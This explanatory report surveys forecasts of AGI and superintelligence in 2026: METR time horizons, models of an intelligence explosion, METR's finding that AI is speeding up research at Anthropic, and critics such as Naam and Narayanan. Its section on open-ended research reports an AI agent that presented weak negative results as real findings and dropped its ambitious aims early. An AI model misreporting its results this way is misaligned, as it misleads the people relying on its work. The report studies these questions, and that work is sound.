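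Monroe attributes a similar statement to Sam Altman, but the widely quoted words from the launch are Brockman's. A few days earlier, Altman had reportedly told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he was inclined to call it "an irrelevant marketing term". These quotes come from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), apparently a bot-written blog, so the wording may not be exact. Altman had sounded keener on the idea that summer, when he said in another podcast that AGI was very near and that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 was close to the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's summary for a Chinese financial news site.

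The psychologist Gary Marcus called the declarations premature, according to a French report, *Jensen Huang, PDG de Nvidia, déclare que « l'AGI est arrivée »*. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls Astra "proto-AGI". He credits it with a major advance in using computers and learning quickly, but finds no public evidence that it is better than people at most economically valuable work, which is the standard for AGI in OpenAI's own charter. Monroe complains that enthusiasts treat even a simple request for evidence as heresy.

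Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments, is weaker evidence than it looks because it depended heavily on the software around the model. Nvidia had reported 100% on the test's public environments in August, before Astra came out, using its own software for running agents (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate ordinary programs, Astra scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task.

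By the charter's definition, then, the September declarations were early. By Agüera y Arcas's they were at least three years late.

### METR's time horizon

People who expect AGI soon usually rely on trends more than on any single model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the trend they quote most, METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, it was about 110 minutes.

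To calculate it, METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half for any value of k. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

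METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the metric. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

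METR updated its results in November 2026 with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models including Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

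### Projecting to month-long tasks

These figures are enough for a rough projection. The number of months until the horizon reaches a target is:

months = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

If the horizon was 40 hours when Astra came out in September 2026, and a month's work is 160 hours, then a one-month horizon is four times the current one, or two doublings away.

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
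|---|---|---|---|
| Half of month-long tasks (160 hours) | 2 | November 2027 | May 2027 |
| 80% of month-long tasks, if k is 1 | 4 | January 2029 | January 2028 |
| Half of year-long tasks (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | December 2029 | July 2028 |

Requiring the higher success rate adds more than a year at the slow pace and eight months at the fast one. The higher rate matters because an employer who gives an agent a month's work will want much better than even odds that the agent will finish it.

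The starting point is uncertain. In the version of the test it released in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. An error that large is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move the dates in the table by about eight months at the slow pace and five at the fast one.

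However, multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for the models he studied. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some past progress was easier than it looks on the chart, and nobody knows whether there is a similar range between a week and a year where difficulty barely rises, or one where it rises sharply.

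Forecasters who extrapolated the trend this year were too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, and a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Astra's horizon of a working week is at about the 80th percentile of her January forecast, although METR has changed the tasks since then.

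The projection covers only software, and AGI requires much more. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some profession is a hundredth of its horizon in software, that profession is 6.6 doublings behind, or about four years at the slow pace and just over two at the fast one. This is the best part of the argument from trends, because it makes even a very large gap look temporary, but it works only if AI is improving in that profession at a similar rate.

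The claim that AGI is near can mean within ten years, but some forecasters expect the change much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Their forecasts came after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate.

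### Learning on the job and working with hands

A language model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can use its context, the text it is working from, and developers can store notes for it to look up later. Reynolds says these techniques only "fake persistence". Someone who has worked at a firm for two years has learned a lot that nobody wrote down, such as which client exaggerates and which spreadsheet is wrong.

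A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay doesn't expect models to start learning as they work any time soon. The commenter thinks this would probably take too much computing power and that developers would lose some control over what their models become. Another commenter doubts that full AGI will arrive within two or three years, because human memory relies on perhaps six to twelve separate systems, by the commenter's count, and AI has rough substitutes for about three.

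Someone who expects AGI sooner can reply that models don't have to learn as people do. AI could write practice tasks for a missing skill, write the programs that grade them, and train the next model on both. A third commenter expects this to produce "slow-learning AGI" and puts the chance of AGI by some point between 2032 and 2035 at 80 to 90%. The method should suit skills that thousands of firms need, but it seems a clumsy way to learn about one client.

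The objection would be much weaker if an agent spent three months at a firm and then did that firm's work clearly better than a fresh copy with the same notes. Better long-term planning alone wouldn't weaken it much, because the fresh copy would plan just as well.

Weak physical control counts against AGI only under some definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out of theirs, but care work, construction and cooking are a large share of what people are paid for, so it could matter a great deal under OpenAI's charter. Altman said in the summer that within two to three years robots would become popular as suddenly as ChatGPT did. The commenter who doubts that models will soon learn as they work also thinks current methods are going in the wrong direction on physical control. A robot that could cook in a stranger's kitchen without practising there first would be good evidence for Altman's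 prediction.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The method requires a way to recognise success. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good.

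METR's November update included open-ended tasks, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the open-ended tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short, but he added that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

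This is the most serious objection to the argument from trends because it concerns the rate of improvement as well as the current level. The four-year or two-year lag applies if AI's judgement is improving as fast as its coding, but if its judgement is barely improving, the gap widens every month. One failure can't show which is true. To find out, METR's staff would have to give next year's models the same design task. If those models produced several tests that the staff wanted to use, Kapoor would have good reason to reconsider.

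AI has become much more useful to software engineers, even though a lot of their work is hard to check. But METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests on it.

### The view that AGI needs a breakthrough

Some researchers, of whom Yann LeCun is the best known, think that the missing abilities have a common cause and that improving large language models won't produce them. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the whole internet. It would be "much more compact than us", would have read far less and would learn much better. A small model that learned a new science from a few textbooks would meet his standard, but a giant model wouldn't, however capable it became.

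Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra. He said in September that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Two months later, AI had produced proofs that specialists had been seeking for decades, which is hard to describe as doing familiar work faster. He could still reply that mathematics is a special case, and an original idea in a field without proofs would be better evidence against his view.

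The need for a breakthrough doesn't determine when AGI will arrive. Researchers might find one next year, perhaps with help from AI, or not for fifty years. LeCun's forecast was close to the ten-year line, so someone can agree with him about language models and still accept the AGI claim.

### Expecting AGI but not superintelligence

Someone with the AGI-only position thinks these objections will fail, or already have, but doubts that AI will greatly surpass the best people. Mowshowitz argues that even human-level AI should be alarming. It would make it easier for criminals to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons, and could concentrate power among very few people. Companies that used it well would far outperform their competitors. He thinks existing laws are inadequate for any of this.

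Besides bottlenecks and a low ceiling on what intelligence can achieve, he gives other reasons why people accept AGI but not superintelligence. Some think little is left to discover. Others accept that progress is speeding up but dismiss the idea that the acceleration could itself accelerate, because it sounds like science fiction.

Mowshowitz thinks people who hold this position confuse the existence of a limit with being close to it. There may be a maximum possible skill at negotiation, for instance, but nothing suggests that the best human negotiators are near it. He adds that an AI with every human mental ability, running faster and more cheaply in many copies, would easily outdo any person or group.

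That second argument doesn't quite refute the position. A system that only matched the best lawyer at law and the best chemist at chemistry would be extraordinarily useful, but it wouldn't greatly exceed either of them at their own work, as superintelligence requires. Someone who expects only AGI can accept such a system and expect AI to level off there. The argument is better evidence of how strange a future with only AGI would be, and that strangeness is hard to reconcile with a belief that daily life will stay much the same.

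Mowshowitz calls the position coherent because present methods and resources could run out before AI reaches superintelligence. AI companies could still make enormous amounts of money in that case, so rising AI sales aren't evidence against the position.

He asks people who hold the position to write down the least impressive thing they think AI will never do, and what they could soon observe that would make them confident they were right. The answers have to be specific. "AI will never be wise" would be useless, because nobody could agree on whether it had happened. "No AI will run a research group whose work independent experts prefer to that of the best human-led groups" is much better. Adding "before 2035" would make it possible to prove the prediction right as well as wrong.

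The commenter who expects slow-learning AGI by 2032 to 2035 guesses that superintelligence has about a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, and that this probability could take another 10 to 15 years to reach 75%. That leaves a 25% chance that it still hasn't arrived in the mid-2040s. The commenter thinks it unreasonable to reject the idea of superintelligence, but gives substantial weight to a long period in which AI reaches AGI but doesn't go far beyond it.

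## Whether superintelligence follows from human-level AI

Anyone who accepts AGI but doubts superintelligence expects AI to level off near the best humans, or to improve so slowly beyond them that people never fall far behind. The classic argument against this view dates from 1965. According to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, it came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs.

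### Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

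Good's machine is already superintelligent when the argument begins, so he doesn't show how AI would get there from the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He called human-level AI simply "AI" and anything beyond it "AI+". "AI++" is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument goes like this:

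1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

The second premise depends on how people build the AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can extend that method to produce superhuman intelligence. Chalmers thought researchers would probably reach the human level by a method they could extend, and that extending it would take them past that level. Training bigger models on more data looks like such a method, though people dispute how far it extends.

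In the third premise, AI+ builds something better than itself, which builds something better still. This leads far beyond the human level only if the steps don't shrink too fast. If each new system improves on the last by half as much as the one before, with gains of 10 points on some scale, then 5, then 2.5, the improvement can continue forever without the total gain reaching 20. Chalmers therefore also had to assume that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

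Chalmers used the word "defeaters" for anything that might prevent a step. A war, a shortage of materials or a lack of motivation could be one. For example, people might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might decide not to build AI++. A worldwide ban on superintelligence wouldn't refute his argument, since a ban is a defeater. Because his conclusion allows for defeaters, it is easier to accept than a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by a particular date.

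In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do eight hours of human work in about 29 seconds. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, so it might have ideas that a person wouldn't reach even with unlimited time.

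AGI is closest to the forms of superintelligence that come from greater speed or many copies, because a company with one human-level AI could run it on faster chips or run a million copies without any further discovery about intelligence. However, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel increase AI's capabilities dramatically. A million average chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to the world champion.

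### Two routes past the human level

AI could become superintelligent in two ways. AI might do the research that improves AI, with each generation speeding up the next, which implies an intelligence explosion. Or people might keep improving AI much as they do now, and progress might continue past the human level without implying an explosion.

Chess programs overtook the best human player in the late 1990s and kept improving for decades without an intelligence explosion, because programmers kept working on them and computers kept getting faster. AI has improved much more quickly at mathematics. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) quotes Dwarkesh Patel's summary that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most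 famous problems in mathematics. People still led most of the research behind that improvement.

One objection is that language models learn mainly from human writing. A commenter on Mowshowitz's pills essay argues that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of its training data, so each equal gain takes about ten times as much data as the last. AI far above the human level would then need enormous amounts of text better than anything people have written, and in the sciences, producing that text would require physical experiments. The commenter thinks better software alone might take AI from the equivalent of an IQ of 150 to 200, but not to 1,000.

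Another commenter disputed that improvement is logarithmic, because a model's errors in predicting text fall by a different mathematical rule. The first commenter replied that people have observed steady improvement from exponentially growing resources. The objection is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning needs no superhuman examples to copy.

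### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a simple way to describe research that gets harder as it succeeds. If A is the level of AI software, then:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, which doubles when software achieves the same result with half the computing power. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes A grow 52% faster. If β is 0.5, doubling A slows its growth by 29%.

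While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy equipment. If AI did all of it, better software would also mean more research effort, because the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers, or better ones. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Growth then speeds up only if λ/β exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the same question as whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a similar model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Below the threshold, growth fades towards zero, and above it, capability becomes infinite in finite time.

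The table shows how long each doubling of A takes if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 12 months | 13.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 12 months | 30.6 months |
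| Total for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 16.7 years |

Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last when β is 0.5, and about 11% more when β is 0.75. The explosive case doesn't look explosive for years, and the fading case still makes software a thousand times better in less than 17 years. In the explosive case, the formula gives an infinite value of A after about 15 years. A can't really become infinite, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to slow growth before then.

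### A sudden jump in effort, and a shortage of chips

The table is based on the assumption that when AI takes over the research, it starts with the same effort that people were making. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives a reason to expect much more effort. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but companies could copy AI researchers and run the equivalent of millions.

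If effort jumped a hundredfold, with λ at 0.6, A would immediately grow about 16 times faster. Even with β at 0.75, where the loop can't sustain itself, ten doublings of A would take about 13 months instead of nearly 17 years.

That leaves out experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the fact that AI research needs computing power to run them, as well as labour. If labour and computing power matter equally, R is the square root of their product. With computing power fixed, a hundred times more labour would increase R only tenfold, and growth would be about four times faster. After that, each doubling of A would raise R by 41%, so the loop would accelerate only if λ/2 were greater than β.

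| What happens when AI takes over the research | Ten doublings if β = 0.5 | Ten doublings if β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort starts at the human level and grows with A | 7.5 years | 17 years |
| Effort jumps a hundredfold, then grows with A | 6 months | 13 months |
| Labour jumps a hundredfold and grows with A, but computing power stays fixed | 5 years | 15 years |

The truth is probably between the last two rows, because companies keep buying chips and better software lets researchers run more experiments on each chip. These dates depend more on whether a shortage of computing power holds back research than on whether the ratio λ/β is above or below 1.

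A thousandfold improvement in software is also less dramatic than it sounds. The commenter who expects slow-learning AGI by 2032 to 2035 guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 used about six times as much effective computing power as Opus 4.5. If so, a thousandfold improvement would equal almost four successive jumps of that size. That might take a model from human level to well beyond it, but nobody knows how far above the best humans a given increase in effective computing power would put it.

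Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (GovAI, October 2026) puts estimates from recent AI progress into a more detailed model. In this model, an explosion requires AI to become capable of more research tasks and cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do, and neither improvement can replace the other. Tadepalli estimates that, with fixed computing power and human labour, capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion, but efficiency is right at the borderline. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in that result.

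AI can also help to improve things other than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models research in several sectors at once. An advance in one sector can raise the productivity of research in another, and higher output can pay for more research. Both effects can offset diminishing returns, so better chips and larger budgets might sustain a feedback loop that software improvements alone could not, though it would presumably run more slowly.

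### The pace of progress at Anthropic

In September 2026, scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they urged governments to act. The best evidence about how close such an explosion is came in November, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

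Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

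The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

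METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but thought other factors had helped start it in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The public figures also mostly concern well-specified tasks, where AI has always improved fastest. They are decent evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence about the cause.

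Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic has a formal threshold for this possibility. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its review of Anthropic's risk report or see the redacted evidence. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that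 those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. AI improves through more training compute and better software, and AI researchers directly affect only the software. If each had contributed half of past progress, software would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

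Software research depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, she reasons, the labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour every month. Her final guess is about ten times the labour, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, but developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

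If Cotra is right, AI is already an extraordinary research tool. Her estimate also implies steep diminishing returns, since ten times the labour yields only twice the progress. Under the same assumptions, progress at four times the old rate would require software to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the labour, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. That could be reached if AI's contribution keeps growing as it has in the past year. In her subtitle, Cotra says the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", but nobody yet has enough data to know whether it will.

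GovAI reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days.

The 26% can't by itself explain a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, doing 26% of the work instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work, so Cotra's figure and Anthropic's are compatible only if AI also speeds up most of the work that people still lead. The percentage also depends on how research is divided into tasks. Epoch AI has proposed a list of more than sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, which would make such figures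 easier to compare.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the normal-technology essay, doesn't think Anthropic's chart implies that an explosion is close. He argues that delegating a task to AI is different from automating it, and that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process, speeding up progress or achieving recursive self-improvement. On the chart, the share of research that AI does with full autonomy was still 0%. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, so he thinks even fully automating the tasks would not cause a sudden jump.

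He also cites software, where output hasn't exploded even on teams that have AI write nearly all their code. In science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

METR's estimate is a partial answer to his argument. It is based on how quickly the finished models improved, so if it is right, faster work has already led to faster progress at one company, at least on well-specified tasks. It doesn't show that the human part of the work will disappear. Narayanan hopes it won't, because human involvement gives people a chance to keep control. He would rather regulators focus on fully closed loops than on superintelligence.

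### Research that agents still do badly

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents have beaten human experts at some research tasks scored on a fixed measure, such as optimising models about as capable as GPT-2, an early language model. The study instead tested an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on questions with no single score to improve, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

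The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed research directions much like those the authors had chosen, but it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. It spent less than half of its budget and finished with hours left.

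The agent also responded poorly to criticism. It repeatedly sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agent added caveats to its existing results instead of running better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

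There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. But the agent's own AI reviewers also rejected its drafts, so human bias is unlikely to be the main reason for the result. The models are a bigger limitation, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger ones since.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, even though he agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't work as his video editor. He thinks AI research is unusually easy for AI to learn because, as in mathematics, a computer can check much of the work. For example, it can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly a model masters a new video game, or whether a model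 trained only on writing up to 1700 can work out general relativity.

Patel argues that improvements by these measures tend to help everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems. Patel therefore expects AI that is good only at AI research to produce AI that is good at most things, with as much progress in one year as between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

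Cindy Wu objected on X that choosing a measure and collecting the data to improve it is most of the work. Patel replied with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in models' initial training between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text, which requires expertise only in machine learning.

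That is a good answer about the data, but the study by Kirgis and colleagues is still a problem for Patel. The agent could run experiments, but it designed them badly and didn't recover from dead ends. Patel can reply that AI research has many results that a computer can check, so models should improve with practice, as they did at mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent can't learn to choose hypotheses, or to recognise a failed approach, just by improving a score. Testing newer models on questions from other unpublished papers would show whether they are getting better at these skills.

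### Ideas that cost more each year

Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but denies that this would cause an intelligence explosion even if AI did the research by itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, whereas Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion about half the time. Results this far apart suggest that the available data can't yet settle the question. Naam asks for better data and says that he could be wrong, as forecasters have often been about AI.

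Smith sums up Naam's reasons. Data from OpenAI suggested that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. Each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating.

METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, counts against that last reason, at least for Anthropic. Naam could fairly point to the figure of 1.4 for all developers, or to the analyses that found almost no acceleration. His argument about resources is stronger because it doesn't require progress to be slow. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made a similar argument in November. According to Smith, they agree that AI progress has sped up, but show that each unit of progress has required more research spending. Their economic model of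 self-improvement suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

If a company makes progress twice as fast by spending four times as much, each dollar buys half as much progress. The acceleration then ends when the money runs out, unless AI lowers the cost of research faster than the remaining ideas get harder. We can use data from the years when people did nearly all the research to estimate how quickly ideas got harder, but not how much research will cost when AI does it. Garicano and Imas therefore have good evidence about β but much less about how R will grow.

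### Superintelligence without a schedule or an explosion

The commenter who expects slow-learning AGI by 2032 to 2035 thinks language models could train their own successors without leading to superintelligence on any predictable date. These models could keep making progress indefinitely without people, which is what the commenter means by AGI. But they might be no faster than people at having new ideas, because they would acquire each deep skill through a slow round of training.

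Superintelligence would probably require a way for models to learn deep skills quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. The commenter says the only charted trends leading there are growth in computing power and in general interest in AI. Once somebody found a method, though, a company could scale it up from a prototype very fast, using the huge data centres already built for other models. The AGIs might also choose not to look for such a method if they were wiser than people and took the danger seriously, which Chalmers would have counted as a defeater.

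Someone can coherently accept both AGI and superintelligence while rejecting the usual timetable if they think superintelligence depends on a method nobody has discovered yet. This view also explains why forecasts of the gap between the two vary so much, since forecasters can use a trend to estimate when a known method will reach a target but not when somebody will discover a new one.

In November, Smith wrote that he was increasingly sceptical of the focus on the explosion. Nearly every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He had given a reason for his doubt in his September preface to Naam's essay, where he argued that AI is already superhuman in many respects and, even at the present rate of progress, will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He wrote that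 the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027.

The feedback model gives Smith some support, because even the fading loop with no initial jump makes software a thousand times better in 17 years. But the date matters to anyone who has to prepare. A government that expects superintelligence in 2040 has time to train inspectors, test safeguards and negotiate with other countries. It could do very little of this in a year. Smith's forecast also depends on ordinary progress continuing for another fourteen years. If Naam is right that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, somebody will have to keep paying for them, or AI will have to make research much cheaper.

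## How much a superintelligence could do

Noah Smith expects AI in 2040 to look godlike, with or without an intelligence explosion. Many people who accept that machines will become smarter than any person don't expect them to look godlike, because they doubt that the extra intelligence would achieve much.

Some people who doubt that a superintelligence could do much may think that no mind could be much better than the best people at persuading, planning and inventing. These are cognitive tasks, so anyone who thinks this rejects the superintelligence claim itself. Others may accept that an AI could be far better at all of these tasks, but think that voters, courts and slow chemical processes would keep it from changing much.

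The doubters rely on some or all of these premises:

- Intelligence is not one quantity, so nothing can simply have much more of it.
- Knowledge comes from experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is.
- Each increase in intelligence helps less than the last.
- Physical and political obstacles remain, whatever anyone knows.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander have argued for years about how much a superintelligence could do. In 2022 they joined a debate about whether bigger language models would eventually do all human intellectual work. Scott Aaronson, who published part of the debate on his blog, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

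In a post on X on September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he thinks such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He called most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous" and gave four arguments against them. Alexander replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered at much greater length in November.

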